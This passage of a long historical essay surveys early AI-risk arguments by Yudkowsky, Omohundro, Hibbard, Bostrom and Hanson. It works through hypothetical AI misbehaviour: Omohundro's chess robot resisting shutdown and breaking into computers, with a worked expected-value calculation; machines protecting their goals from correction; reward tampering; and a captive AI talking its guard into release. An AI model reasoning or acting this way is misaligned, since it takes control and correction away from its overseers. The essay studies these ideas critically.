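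"Coherence" meant strong agreement among many people whose volitions were fairly predictable and consistent, without strong opposition from others. Unlike in a majority vote, a firm, clear preference of 10% of humanity might outweigh a weak and confused preference of 60%. The AI would also need less agreement to prevent something than to bring it about. For example, if people's distant, wiser selves greatly valued cheesecake for reasons nobody today could follow, the AI would have a decent reason not to destroy any, but little reason to fill the world with it. If people's volitions were too chaotic to predict, a young AI was supposed to call a programmer or shut itself down instead of guessing.

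Yudkowsky acknowledged that much of his proposal was missing. He called the procedure for predicting volitions "something complicated" and his three measures improvised. He thought it was probably impossible to predict in detail how billions of people would influence each other. He also thought the hardest part of Friendly AI was finding any way to specify goals without accidentally killing everyone, and that choosing a goal was the second-hardest. For example, a machine rewarded whenever someone pressed a button might fill the solar system with records of its reward. He feared that people would argue about the ideal goal instead because that was easier and more fun.

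Another difficulty is that the first version of the procedure must specify how much weight to give a strong preference, or which influences count as growing up together. Yudkowsky hoped that people's volitions would correct any mistakes in the procedure, but a faulty procedure could get those volitions wrong. The result would also be hard to check, because someone who objected might be wrong by the standards of a wiser self. Yudkowsky saw how dangerous this reasoning would be if people used it, and wrote that nobody should believe a politician who claims to follow Fred's volition while Fred protests.

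### The 2008 risk chapter

Yudkowsky set out his mature position in a chapter for *Global Catastrophic Risks*, a book that Bostrom edited with the astronomer Milan Ćirković. When he circulated a draft in 2006, Yudkowsky asked people to replace links to *Creating Friendly AI* with links to the new text. The draft opens by claiming that the greatest danger of AI is that "people conclude too early that they understand it." Yudkowsky contrasted civil engineers, who can promise that a bridge will carry 30 tons because they choose a design they can analyse, with alchemists, who expected to turn lead into gold without knowing how. He feared that AI researchers would work like alchemists, collecting methods that seemed to work until they had a powerful machine, and would then believe it was friendly without understanding what would make it so.

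In the published version, *Artificial intelligence as a positive and negative factor in global risk* (2008), Yudkowsky divided the possible mistakes into two kinds. In a technical failure, the code does not do what its programmers think it does. He illustrated this with a well-known story, which he noted might be apocryphal, about a neural network that the US Army trained to spot camouflaged tanks. It did well on the test photographs but failed in use. The network had learned to recognise the weather, because the photographs with tanks had been taken on cloudy days and the others on sunny days.

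In a philosophical failure, the programmers build the wrong thing, even though it works as they intended. Many early communists were honest idealists who did not know what communist states would be like. If they had built a machine to bring about communism, it could have worked perfectly and still ruined people's lives. Coherent extrapolated volition was meant to avoid this kind of failure by leaving open what a good society would be like, but it does not address technical failure.

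Yudkowsky's chapter gives no date for AI, although he had once aimed for 2010. He already objected to brain-based forecasts, as he would again in 2021, on the grounds that nobody could measure how far researchers were from understanding intelligence. Instead of a date, he specified an order of work, in which researchers had to develop a theory of Friendly AI before anyone built a powerful machine. He said they would have to start training years before anyone urgently needed them, and that they could not invent friendliness at the last moment and add it to a finished design.

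Leaving out the date made the forecast more honest but harder to test. Without a date, theorists also risked starting so early that they studied the wrong kind of machine. Yudkowsky distrusted neural networks, whose workings even their builders could not read, and hoped for designs that people could understand. In the 2020s, companies built their most capable systems from neural networks. His picture of developers getting impressive results from methods they do not fully understand describes that decade well, but much of his design work assumed a different kind of program.

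### Omohundro's chess robot

Steve Omohundro, a computer scientist who ran the company Self-Aware Systems, argued in *The basic AI drives* (2008) that sufficiently advanced AI systems would tend to improve themselves, protect their goals from change, defend themselves and acquire resources, whatever their designers had asked for. In a talk in Memphis that March, he illustrated how a harmless goal could make a machine dangerous with the example of a robot whose only goal is to play chess. He expected it to resist being unplugged, break into other computers and act like "a human sociopath obsessed with playing chess."

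A simple calculation, with invented numbers, shows how the resource-seeking arises. Suppose a robot values nothing except the number of games it wins, and that it wins 60 games a day on its own computer. It could spend one day breaking into a second computer and win 120 games a day from then on. Over a year:

stay on one computer: 365 × 60 = 21,900 wins

take the second computer: 364 × 120 = 43,680 wins

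If there is a 25% chance that someone catches the robot on the first day and switches it off for good, the second plan still gives an average of 32,760 wins. The risk would have to be about 50% to deter the robot. The calculation does not take the second computer's owner into account. A similar calculation gives the robot a reason to prevent anyone from switching it off, since it wins no games without power. *Rational Agents Have Universal Drives* (2013), a later version of the argument, extends this reasoning to murder, because the robot's goal attaches no penalty to killing.

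Omohundro (2009), in *AGI-08 Talk*, used a theorem from economics to explain why so many systems would calculate like this. An agent with inconsistent preferences can lose resources for nothing. For example, someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis will keep paying to travel in circles. A consistent agent behaves as if it scored every outcome and chose the action with the highest expected score. Omohundro thought a machine able to rewrite itself would remove its inconsistencies and then protect its scoring rule, because with a different rule it would no longer pursue its present goals.

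The theorem requires consistency but does not determine what a machine must value. A robot whose only goal was to win the current game would gain nothing from a second computer tomorrow, and one that gave enough weight to other people's property would leave it alone. The dangerous behaviour comes from goals that extend far into the future, can always be served better with more resources, and leave out everything else people care about. Simple goals easily have all three features. Omohundro wanted designers to build human values into the scoring rule. He thought that blocking machines' access to their own code could not stop them from improving themselves, because they would treat the barrier as another problem to solve.

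Yudkowsky had already described the same resistance to a change of goals in 2001, with his example of the green-car machine. Omohundro made the point more general and based it on economics, so readers could follow it without accepting any claims about seed AI or the Singularity.

### Hibbard on regulation and happiness

Bill Hibbard thought that Yudkowsky had left out politics. In *Critique of the SIAI Guidelines on Friendly AI* (2003), Hibbard quoted Yudkowsky's prediction that any rules Congress adopted would be "completely unworkable", and his hope that the most advanced projects would attract the cleverest researchers, who would be the best at making AI friendly. Hibbard replied that the most powerful machines would run on computers costing billions of dollars, and that the companies and governments that owned them, rather than researchers, would choose the machines' goals to bring themselves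 profit or power. He wanted a public movement to demand regulation and an agency to inspect AI projects.

Hibbard also found that the institute's design recommendations depended on words such as "valid", "good" and "mistaken" without defining them, so whoever built the machine could choose definitions that suited its owner. At the institute's request, he drafted a regulation of the kind he had in mind.

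Hibbard was largely right about who would own advanced AI. Large companies built the leading AI systems of the 2020s, at costs no independent researcher could afford. His remedy was incomplete, because a regulator can require a company to build a machine with safe motives only if somebody knows how to build one.

In 2001 Hibbard proposed training machines to value human happiness, which they would recognise from people's faces, voices and gestures. Yudkowsky used this proposal in his chapter on AI risk as an example of technical failure. He argued that a machine trained on pictures of smiling people might learn a goal that tiny pictures of smiley faces would satisfy equally well, and that a superintelligence with that goal might cover the galaxy with them.

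Hibbard (2006), in *Reply to AIRisk*, accused Yudkowsky of preferring drama to truth. Programmers can train a network to tell a face from a smiley, and he saw a contradiction in a machine clever enough to take over a galaxy but too stupid to notice the difference. *Debunking Fallacies in the Theory of AI Motivation* similarly argues that people would consider it insane to make everyone happy by forcibly rewiring their brains, so it is strange to attribute the idea to a superior intelligence.

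This reply misses part of the problem. The machine may know that a smiley is not a person, just as people who use contraception know that sex evolved for reproduction. Its goal could still include smileys, because training may have fixed what the goal covers before the machine understood much. Hibbard gave a better answer in a revised proposal from 2004, in which people's expressions of agreement would continually teach the machine what counts as happiness. That would catch many errors, although a machine whose goal was approval could learn to produce expressions of agreement without making people happy.

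### Legg on coming second

The computer scientist Shane Legg raised a different objection in the comments on *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*. If Yudkowsky insisted on solving friendliness before he built anything, Legg wrote, he would probably miss important things because he had no concrete design to study. He would also take longer than people who ignored the problem, so someone else would build the first powerful AI, and his work would probably not affect the future.

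Another commenter, Vladimir Nesov, answered that there is no point in being first to build a machine that kills everyone. Yudkowsky added that one team cannot develop friendliness as a separate part while another builds the intelligence. He described Friendly AI research as AI research with most of the possible designs ruled out as unsafe. He had watched other researchers press ahead without understanding even the basic problems, always because someone else might succeed first.

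Nesov's answer explains why a careful team should not become careless, but Legg had asked whether a careful team could make any difference. Yudkowsky's addition makes that question harder for him to answer. If friendliness only works as part of a complete design, a team that is behind cannot follow a later commenter's suggestion to hand it over as a separate part to whoever is about to finish first. The team's theory could still help if the leaders were willing to slow down and learn from it, which depends on the sort of politics Hibbard had asked for.

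Legg went on to help found the AI company DeepMind in 2010. Wei Dai, a computer engineer who had argued with Yudkowsky since 2004, repeats an account in the 2025 essay *Relitigating the Race to Build Friendly AI* that Legg first encountered the idea of general AI in a talk Yudkowsky gave in 2000. Yudkowsky also introduced DeepMind's founders to the investor Peter Thiel. The institute, which feared a race to build AI, had thus helped start a company that became one of the leaders in that race.

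### The institute, its donors and the Singularity Summits

The Singularity Institute originally set out to bring about the Singularity as soon as possible. After 2002, as its founder's views changed, it aimed to work out a theory of Friendly AI first and build the AI afterwards. In a video posted in 2011, Yudkowsky described his job as figuring out how to build a Friendly AI and then building one.

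Atkins had funded the institute's early years. In the middle of the decade, Thiel, a co-founder of PayPal, became its most important donor. He also backed the Singularity Summit, a public conference that the institute first held at Stanford University in May 2006 and then every year until 2012. Speakers at the first summit included Kurzweil, Bostrom, Drexler and More, and also the environmental writer Bill McKibben, who opposed much of what they wanted. The summits brought Yudkowsky's concerns to a larger audience, but many people came to hear Kurzweil's optimistic forecasts.

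The institute spent much less time on the technical problem than its plans suggested. In Open Philanthropy's *Conversation about MIRI strategy* (2013), a staff member said that for most of its history the institute had been busy with strategy, building a community and teaching people to reason better. By then other groups had taken over this work. The institute sold the summit and its name, became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2013, and turned to mathematical research.

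Wei Dai thinks the plan to build a Friendly AI was bad even by what people knew at the time. He argues that a small team could never be confident it had found every hidden problem, so it would have to either launch recklessly or never launch. If it succeeded, a few people would hold power over the whole world without most people's consent. In 2004 he had urged the institute to publicise the dangers of AI and look into intelligence amplification, Vinge's preferred route. The researcher Steven Byrnes replied that every alternative had similar faults. He also doubted that the plan had encouraged DeepMind, whose founders probably expected the institute to fail, but he thought publicity about superintelligence might have hastened its arrival.

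### The call for a halt in 2025

Yudkowsky eventually concluded that nobody was going to solve the problem in time. In September 2025 he and Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argue that a superintelligence built with anything like present methods would kill everyone, and ask governments to agree to stop its development worldwide. Under their plan, an international authority would monitor the powerful chips needed to train AI systems. They suggest limiting unmonitored owners to a number of chips that could be as low as eight of the best from 2024, and want governments to be ready to use force to destroy an illegal data centre.

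In 1999 Yudkowsky told his followers to move their work abroad if the United States banned it. In the 2008 chapter he still thought that relying on everyone in the world to hold back was unworkable, because one small group could defeat the effort. The new proposal is meant to avoid this problem by controlling chips, which only a few factories can make. It would fail if researchers learned to build a superintelligence with a small number of ordinary computers, which is roughly what he expected in 2001.

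The book repeats several premises from 2001: a machine can be extremely intelligent without being good, it can kill people without hating them, as a side effect of pursuing something else, and people can't count on restraining it once it is far more capable than they are. Yudkowsky had put the first two to the economist Bryan Caplan in 2016. Caplan readily agreed that AI systems are "not automatically nice" but remained unconvinced of the overall danger. Yudkowsky gave up his belief that friendliness would take little extra effort and his confidence that regulation would do more harm than good.

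The largest remaining disagreement is over how certain disaster must be to justify a halt. Ethics Unwrapped's *AI Ethics If Someone Builds It Will We All Die*, from the University of Texas, finds that the many uncertainties about future AI "deeply handicap" Yudkowsky and Soares's case. *A Reply to MacAskill on If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* argues that even someone who doubts parts of that case should see at least a 10% chance of ruin in a race to superintelligence. The philosopher William MacAskill responded that Yudkowsky and Soares claim far more than 10%, and that he knew of nobody who put the risk that low and thought only a global moratorium could reduce it. He favours slowing an intelligence explosion without stopping AI development.

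## Nick Bostrom: from a date for superintelligence to existential risk

Yudkowsky, Soares and MacAskill disagree over how much risk would justify halting work on superintelligence. By 2003, Nick Bostrom had developed much of the vocabulary for such arguments in three papers that contain hardly any dates. He had begun with a forecast much like Moravec's and Kurzweil's.

### The 1997 forecast and its postscripts

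Bostrom's *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1997), written while he was at the London School of Economics, made a case for expecting superhuman AI within the first third of the twenty-first century. He relied on two estimates of the brain's computing power: Moravec's 10^14 ops and his own upper figure of 10^17 ops, rounded down from 2.5 × 10^17.

Counting from the fastest computer of December 1997 (1.5 × 10^12 ops), the rounding makes a difference to the dates for hardware parity:

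| Estimate of the brain | Doublings needed | If power doubles every 12 months | If it doubles every 18 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^14 ops | 6.1 | 2004 | 2007 |
| 10^17 ops | 16.0 | 2014 | 2022 |
| 2.5 × 10^17 ops (unrounded) | 17.3 | 2015 | 2024 |

Bostrom's published dates for the upper estimate, 2015 to 2024, fit the unrounded figure, so he probably calculated the dates before rounding.

His fifteen-year guess for the software meant that neuroscientists would know enough about the brain by about 2012. He imagined a machine that would learn as a child does, using cameras, microphones and robot limbs. Building one would be very difficult if every human ability depended on its own complicated inborn circuit, but Bostrom collected evidence that most do not. In one experiment, researchers redirected visual signals in newborn ferrets to the part of the brain that normally handles sound, which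 then became sensitive to visual features. In people blind since early childhood, the visual cortex can help process what their fingers feel as they read Braille.

These findings suggest that much of the cortex is a general learning device, so its design may be fairly simple. They don't show how soon anyone would work out the design. Bostrom thought the brain might use only two or three learning rules and that scientists were not far from knowing them, but he had no way to measure how far.

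In August 2000 he reported that IBM expected its Blue Gene computer to exceed 10^15 ops in about 2005. By October 2005, when he noted that hardware had passed Moravec's estimate without a breakthrough in AI, the fastest version of Blue Gene had reached about a quarter of IBM's target. He also mentioned Blue Brain, a project to simulate neurons in much more detail than he had thought necessary. Simulating a whole brain at that level of detail would need about 2 × 10^19 ops, or 200 times his upper estimate. He thought this figure would be an upper limit on what human-level intelligence could require, since the simulation would probably include a lot of irrelevant detail. The highest figure under discussion was now 200,000 times the lowest.

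In March 2008 Bostrom explained that he had chosen the word "case" deliberately and that someone could also make a case against. All things considered, he put the probability of superintelligence by 2033 at less than 50%. The clarification was reasonable, but it makes the forecast hard to test, because "less than 50%" could mean 45% or 5%.

### The definition of existential risk

By 2001 Bostrom was more concerned with what could go wrong. That May, Bostrom (2001) told other transhumanists that he had a presentable version of a paper on human extinction, which he had just given at a Foresight Institute gathering. He thanked Bill Joy and others for discussing it with him.

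Bostrom (2002), in *Existential Risks*, sorted risks by how many people they affect and how badly. At the personal level, someone can recover from a car theft but not from a fatal crash. A recession is the recoverable example for a country, and genocide is the final one for a people. Thinning of the ozone layer would be global, but humanity could recover from it. Existential risks are both global and final, because a bad outcome would "annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential".

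Bostrom separated these risks from others because people have learned to handle danger by trial and error, which doesn't work if they can't recover from the first error. He also counted a risk as existential if people had reason to fear it at the time, even if they later found that they were safe. Before the first atomic test, for example, some scientists worried that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. That turned out to be physically impossible, but they had to decide with the knowledge they had.

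He divided existential disasters into four classes, using "posthuman" for a society of people whom technology has given much greater abilities and much longer lives:

| Class | What happens | One of Bostrom's examples |
|---|---|---|
| Bang | Intelligent life from Earth dies out suddenly | Someone releases nanobots that destroy the biosphere |
| Crunch | People survive but never become posthuman | A world government permanently stops technological progress |
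| Shriek | A posthuman society arises, but only a small part of what was possible and desirable | One uploaded person becomes superhuman and stops anyone else from uploading |
| Whimper | A posthuman society gradually loses what people value | Competition eliminates everyone who spends resources on things like play |

Bostrom's definition of existential risk includes much more than extinction, and it depends on an opinion about humanity's potential. If people lived happily for another million years with the technology of 2002, Bostrom would count that as a disaster. He called it "technological arrest" and classed it as a crunch. Someone who sees nothing wrong with that future could accept everything he wrote about extinction and still reject much of his list. He acknowledged this difficulty for shrieks, another of his categories, which nobody can identify without deciding what is desirable.

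Bostrom ranked badly programmed superintelligence fourth among the bangs, behind the deliberate misuse of nanotechnology, nuclear war, and the possibility that we live in a computer simulation and someone shuts it down. He offered the ranking only as a basis for discussion. In his example, people ask a superintelligence to solve a mathematical problem, and it turns all the matter in the solar system into a computer to solve it, killing the person who asked. He also listed superintelligence among the shrieks, because a flawed one might leave people alive but in a poor future, and a small group that controlled the first one might impose its own values on everyone.

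Bostrom said his subjective opinion was that it would be misguided to put the total probability of an existential disaster below 25%, and that the best estimate might be considerably higher. He gave no period for the figure and did not show how much came from each class of risk, so it cannot be compared directly with Leslie's estimate for extinction within five centuries. He added that even a risk of about 1% would deserve very serious attention, and that would be enough to justify most of his recommendations.

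### Differential technological development

Like Drexler and Vinge, Bostrom doubted that governments could permanently ban a technology with large commercial value. An imperfect ban may be good enough for chemicals that damage the ozone layer, but a single breach could be fatal with nanobots that copy themselves in the wild. He thought people had more influence over the order in which technologies arrive, and that they should try to delay dangerous ones and speed up beneficial ones, especially those that protect against other technologies. He called this policy differential technological development.

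For biotechnology, this would mean promoting vaccines, antiviral drugs and sensors while holding back biological weapons, and for nanotechnology, having defences in place before many groups could attack. Drexler had suggested something similar, but Bostrom turned it into a general rule. Governments would have to do less to follow this rule than to carry out Joy's relinquishment, because a delay of a few years can be enough if a defence is ready by then.

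To follow the rule, people have to be able to tell dangerous technologies from beneficial ones. One of Bostrom's own examples shows how hard that can be. Australian researchers wanted to make a contraceptive virus to control mice, a proposal that a policymaker would probably have classified as pest control. The researchers accidentally produced a form of mousepox that killed every unvaccinated mouse and half of the vaccinated ones. They published their results, and others suspected that a similar change would make human smallpox deadlier.

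Bostrom also accepted the use of force as a last resort. If a country refused to regulate assemblers, and dangerous replicators were much easier to build than defences, he thought other states might have to attack it preemptively. Yudkowsky and Soares later made a similar argument about illegal data centres. In 2002, however, Bostrom listed superintelligence among the technologies to speed up, and did not propose using force to stop it. He thought it could advise people on policy and help them quickly build defences against nanotechnology. He argued that developing nanotechnology first would do little to reduce the danger from superintelligence, unless people wanted to use nanotechnology for uploading.

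### Paperclips and a philanthropic machine

In 2000 Yudkowsky believed that a superintelligence would be good because it would understand ethics. In *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Bostrom (2003) granted that a superintelligence might reason about ethics better than people do, to the extent that ethical questions have answers. But he treated its goals as a separate matter that its designers would have to settle.

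He illustrated this with a machine whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. It would resist any attempt to change that goal, and if it became powerful enough, it would turn the Earth, and then more and more of space, into paperclip factories. This would happen because a well-meaning team made a serious mistake in designing the machine's goals, not because the machine was hostile to people.

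The paperclip example helps rebut the idea that a very intelligent machine must find such a goal silly, but it doesn't show that engineers are likely to make that particular mistake. The disaster also depends on the machine's power, since a machine with the same goal but ordinary abilities would do little harm. Bostrom thought the first superintelligence might have no rivals and could appear within days of human-level AI. He doubted that its owners could confine it, and cited informal experiments in which Yudkowsky played a captive AI and persuaded the person guarding it to let it out.

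His solution was to make philanthropy the machine's highest goal. He thought that all people, and probably many animals, should get a significant share of the benefits. If the benefits were vast enough, even a tiny share would give someone a very long and very good life, so people would not need to argue much over the exact division. He worried more that the builders would make the machine serve only themselves or whoever had paid for it.

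Bostrom thought such a machine would stay friendly because it would evaluate any change to its goals by the goals it already had. Yudkowsky's factory machine would keep its goal of painting cars green for the same reason.

Bostrom compared a machine with a friendly goal to a friend, who would not be much of a friend if he wanted to become someone who would hurt you. The same argument applies to the paperclip machine, so a mistake in the original goal would also be permanent. Bostrom limited his claim to deliberate changes, so a machine might still lose its goal through a programming error or while learning. He also assumed that the machine had a clearly identifiable highest goal, and he recommended that design so that the argument would apply. Engineers have not been able to write such a goal into the neural networks of the 2020s, which acquire their tendencies through training.

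Bostrom suggested that designers could leave the goal partly undefined and ask the superintelligence to estimate how people would judge an outcome if they had better memories, more intelligence and a very long time to think about it. Yudkowsky published his more elaborate version of this idea, coherent extrapolated volition, a year later. Both proposals required a machine that was already motivated to answer honestly.

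Even so, Bostrom concluded that developing superintelligence "with great care, as soon as possible" would minimise the overall risk. He reasoned that somebody would probably build it eventually, so people would have to face its dangers anyway. If it came before nanotechnology, it might spare them the dangers of nanotechnology.

This is much the same argument Yudkowsky made in 2000, but it is weaker without his belief that intelligence brings morality. Suppose nanotechnology carries a 10% risk of extinction if it comes first, and a superintelligence built immediately carries a 30% risk but removes the danger from nanotechnology if it works. Hurrying then gives a total risk of 30%, while waiting gives 10% plus nine tenths of whatever the risk from superintelligence has become by then. Waiting is therefore safer if researchers can use the time to bring the risk from superintelligence below about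 22%. Bostrom asked for great care but did not discuss how much time that care might take.

### Why a little safety outweighs a long delay

Bostrom (2003), in *Astronomical Waste*, calculated what humanity loses by developing slowly. He considered the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes the Milky Way, and assumed that an advanced civilisation could use the energy of its stars to run human minds as software:

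10^13 stars × 10^42 ops per star ÷ 10^17 ops per mind = 10^38 minds

If a life lasts about a century, each century of delay means the loss of 10^38 possible lives, or roughly 10^29 per second. Readers who doubt that software can have experiences can count biological people instead. With 10 billion people around each star, the loss is still more than 10 trillion possible lives per second.

A utilitarian, who wants as much well-being as possible, might conclude that nothing is more important than speeding up technology. Bostrom argued that safety is more important, because the stars will last for a very long time. Suppose that people could use them for a billion years and that humanity has a 50% chance of getting that far:

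present prospects: 0.50 × 1,000 million years = 500 million

one point safer, 10 million years later: 0.51 × 990 million years = 505 million

The second option is better despite the enormous delay. In this example, a delay would have to last nearly 20 million years to cancel out the benefit of one percentage point of extra safety. Bostrom put the figure at over 10 million years and concluded that utilitarians should make reducing existential risk their first, second, third and fourth priority.

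The conclusion depends on the delay being safe, but not much on the number of stars, which appears on both sides of the comparison. If other existential risks amount to 0.1% a year, ten years of waiting cancels a one-percentage-point reduction in risk. Bostrom could consistently hold that safety is far more important than speed and still want superintelligence soon, because in 2003 he thought nanotechnology made waiting dangerous. A reader who thinks the danger comes mainly from AI can use the same calculation to argue for a long pause.

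Bostrom used "astronomical waste" in his title to mean the loss from reaching the stars late. According to *Astronomical waste*, an entry in an online guide to effective altruism, people who argue for prioritizing the distant future now mostly use the phrase to mean the loss if humanity never reaches the stars or does so badly.

### People who may never exist

Nearly all the value in this calculation belongs to people who do not exist and may never exist. Many philosophers object that such people cannot lose anything, so the only victims of human extinction would be the people alive at the time. On this "person-affecting" view, an action is good or bad only because of how it affects people who exist or who will exist whether or not the action is taken.

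Bostrom replied by working out what follows if the objection is right. In that case, the roughly 6 billion people alive in 2003 would each lose an average of about 40 years of life to extinction. He granted that this would be a disaster on roughly the same scale as world poverty or disease, and would no longer outweigh everything else.

Some existing people might live to benefit from advanced technology if it came in time to stop them ageing. Bostrom argued that technological forecasts are too unreliable for anyone to put the chance of this below about 1%. Since the benefit might be billions of years of life with greatly expanded abilities, a 1% chance could still be worth an astronomical amount. Even someone who cares only about existing people therefore has a strong reason to prevent extinction.

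In this reply, Bostrom conceded that people who hold the person-affecting view have to balance safety against speed, because those alive now will die of old age if technology takes too long. The minimum of 1% is doubtful, since bad forecasts are a reason not to call something impossible but don't show that its probability is 1% rather than one in a million. Bostrom also had to assume that a person could keep benefiting from more and more resources. He admitted that Bill Gates did not seem dramatically happier than people with much less money, but hoped that future technology would be better at turning wealth into well-being.

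Bostrom had already noticed the same problem in *Existential Risks*, but left the question open. If a good future has to include most of the people alive today, 150,000 deaths a day are part of an existential disaster that is already happening, and even a smooth transition eighty years later would come too late.

Bostrom later founded the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford University and, according to his *Curriculum Vitae*, directed it from 2005 until it closed in April 2024. The institute made existential risk an academic subject, and in 2008 it surveyed experts on the probability of several kinds of catastrophe. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom still presented reducing existential risk as humanity's principal moral priority, at least from an impersonal point of view, which also counts people who may never be born.

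### The surgery argument of 2026

In the working paper *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) asks when to launch a superintelligence if only people who are already alive count. He compares the launch to risky surgery for a fatal illness, since about 170,000 people already die every day, and rejects the common comparison with Russian roulette.

In his simplest model, people have an average of 40 years left. A successful superintelligence would keep everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old, and at that death rate people would live about 1,400 years on average. Launching immediately gives a longer expected life if:

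(1 − risk of killing everyone) × 1,400 > 40

This is true for any risk below 97%. In the newsletter *Import AI 445*, Clark (2026) summarised the paper as arguing that superintelligence is worth pursuing even with "a non-zero chance" of killing the species, which makes the paper's claim sound much milder than it is. The threshold is so high mainly because of the 1,400 years. If superintelligence added only 20 years to the average life, the acceptable risk would fall to 33%.

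Bostrom then considered delaying the launch while researchers make the machine safer. If the risk falls by a tenth each year, the best delay is about eight months for a starting risk of 20%, nine years for 50% and fourteen years for 80%. The best delay also depends on how much people discount future years of life. If they discount them by 3% a year, the risk starts at 50%, and research does not reduce it, then under the model it is best never to launch.

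The same model can show how far apart the two moral views are. Suppose people can launch now with a 20% risk of extinction, or wait 50 years and reduce it to 1%. At present death rates, only about 29% of those alive today would survive the wait:

launch now: 0.80 × 1,400 = 1,120 years per person

wait 50 years: 29 + 0.29 × 0.99 × 1,400 ≈ 430 years per person

The 29 years at the start of the second line are how long the average person would live during the wait. Launching now is much better for existing people, but waiting is much better for humanity's long-term future because it raises the chance of survival from 80% to 99%, unless other dangers during the wait cancel that gain.

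So the new paper does not overturn Bostrom's 2003 calculation, in which he had already said that people with a person-affecting view should put more emphasis on speed. In the LessWrong discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, he wrote that he would not argue that this view is correct or that he would endorse it all things considered. He regarded it as one part of a more complicated morality. But he has now done the detailed work for the side that favours speed. In the forum version of the paper, he wrote that he had also planned to analyse the timing that would minimise existential risk, and that this "might never get done".

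His practical advice was "swift to harbor, slow to berth": developers should reach the necessary capability quickly, then pause for months or perhaps a few years before launching, because they can learn most about safety once they have the system to study. He warned that a badly designed pause could move the work into military programmes or become a permanent ban. Developers would also have to stop when a launch would be most profitable, and he conceded that strong competition would make pausing harder.

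The mathematician Olle Häggström, in *Full speed ahead*, read the paper as an argument for accelerating AI and called that position "abhorrent" in present circumstances. On LessWrong, the researcher Jan Kulveit objected that besides long and healthy lives, existing people want their children to be happy and the world not to end, and that a calculation in years of life leaves most of this out. Bostrom answered that people also care about their ageing parents, which is a reason to develop AI sooner, and that governments spend far more on present citizens than on future generations. Governments do spend this way, but that does not show that people would accept a large risk of extinction in exchange for longer lives.

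Other readers asked why he had not given more weight to ways of extending life without superintelligence. Bostrom agreed that better longevity medicine would justify a longer wait, but said progress had so far been slow.

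## Robin Hanson's economic forecast and his 2008 debate with Yudkowsky

Bostrom and Yudkowsky planned for a first superintelligence that might have no rivals. The economist Robin Hanson expected machine minds to change the world just as much, but he thought they would arrive in large numbers, compete for work and borrow money, and that none would take control. He therefore wrote more about who would own the wealth the machines produced than about what the machines would want.

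### Cheap copies of human minds

In *If Uploads Come First*, Hanson (1994) considered what would happen if scientists learned to copy a brain before anyone understood how it thinks. He had worked in AI research for nine years and suspected that designing a mind from scratch was among the hardest tasks people faced, and that uploading might be easier. Researchers would need a good model of how each small part of the brain, such as a single cell, responds to its neighbours. They would then record the state and connections of every part of one person's brain and run the whole model on a computer. Programmers can similarly move a program to a new type of machine without knowing how the program works.

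Hanson's main example was a contract lawyer who has become an upload. Someone offers to pay for a copy of her. The copy would own nothing but would have all her training and could earn a lawyer's wage immediately. She agrees if she thinks the copy's life would be worth living, perhaps even if it had to borrow the price of its own computer and body. She and her copies can keep doing this until a lawyer's wage falls to the lowest level she would accept. Many other lawyers would lose their jobs, and a large share of those still working would be copies of her.

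Few people would want to create copies that had to live in poverty, but Hanson thought a few would be enough to drive wages down. Those willing to work for the least would have the most copies, and lenders would seek them out because they were the most likely to repay. Most uploads would soon be people who valued life even when it was hard or short, and wages would fall towards the cost of keeping an upload running. The argument assumes that uploads are free to copy themselves and too numerous to agree on a minimum wage. Governments could slow the process by restricting copying, although Hanson expected at least one country to allow it.

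Total wealth would still rise, because the economy would have far more workers. Whether a particular person gained would depend on what that person owned. Suppose, with invented numbers, that wages fall by 95% and income from investments rises tenfold:

$40,000 in wages and $10,000 from investments: $2,000 + $100,000 = $102,000

$50,000 in wages and no investments: $2,500

Hanson advised readers to save more, invest in mutual funds and real estate, and look for ways to trade part of their future wages for other assets. He recommended the same preparations in case AI came before uploads. People would have to sell their future wages early, since nobody would pay much for a share of a wage that everyone expected to collapse. The advice does little for people who cannot afford to save. If politicians had to respond, he wanted them to tax uploads and copies instead of banning them, and to give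 the proceeds to those who lost out. He admitted that political systems often fail to make such bargains, and that this one would tax the poor to pay the relatively rich if every copy counted as a person.

He also opposed delaying brain scanning. He argued that if governments held it up for twenty years, computers would keep getting cheaper, so the first uploads would run faster and cost less to copy. The change would then be more sudden, and copies of a few dozen people might fill almost every job. This is a real drawback of waiting, but a government could also use those years to spread ownership more widely, which Hanson's own plan required.

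Hanson compared the worry that uploads might seize everything by force to a worry that short people might kill all the tall people tonight. Short people could do so, he argued, but they don't because they have tall friends and nobody knows which group would be next. Revolts are more common among groups that live apart, such as slaves and segregated classes, so he wanted uploads to live, work and trade with everyone else. This is hard to imagine given his own description of uploads. He calculated that one could be 7 millimetres tall and move about 260 times as fast as a person, and that billions might live in a single high-rise. At that speed, a one-minute conversation with a human would feel like more than four hours to the upload.

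### The 1998 objections to Vinge

In September 1998 Hanson tried to clarify what Vinge was claiming about the Singularity. He invited 34 people to comment, and 13 did (Hanson 1998, *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept*). Vinge answered them, and then anyone could join a two-week discussion on the Extropians' mailing list.

Hanson took Vinge to mean that progress speeds up when the processors involved get faster. He objected that economic growth, his measure of progress, had become much faster over the previous hundred thousand years although human brains had not. He added that growth had hardly changed over the previous century, even though computers had become enormously faster.

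Hal Finney, another member of the list, replied that many things affect the rate of progress, so faster processors could still add to it. He also thought computers might have had little effect because there was still so little computing power compared with all the human brains in the world. A calculation with invented numbers shows why this matters. Suppose computers start with a millionth of humanity's total problem-solving power and double every year:

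after 10 years: 0.1% of the human total

after 20 years: about equal

after 30 years: about 1,000 times the human total

Someone who checked after ten years would find almost no effect on growth and might wrongly conclude that computers would never have one. Finney's reply therefore answers the objection about computers fairly well, as long as programs can use the extra power as effectively as people use their brains.

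Hanson granted that this was a plausible way to think about growth. But he wrote that if computers came to dominate the economy and kept improving at the usual rate, the economy might double every two years, and he was not sure that was fast enough for Vinge's forecast. He also doubted Yudkowsky's illustration of ever-shorter doublings, because nobody expected computers to improve twice as fast if twice as many people worked on them. The discussion disappointed him. Vinge was happy to consider many scenarios, and Hanson concluded that Vinge seemed to use "singularity" to mean only that big changes would come with superhuman minds.

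### Hunting, farming, industry and what might follow

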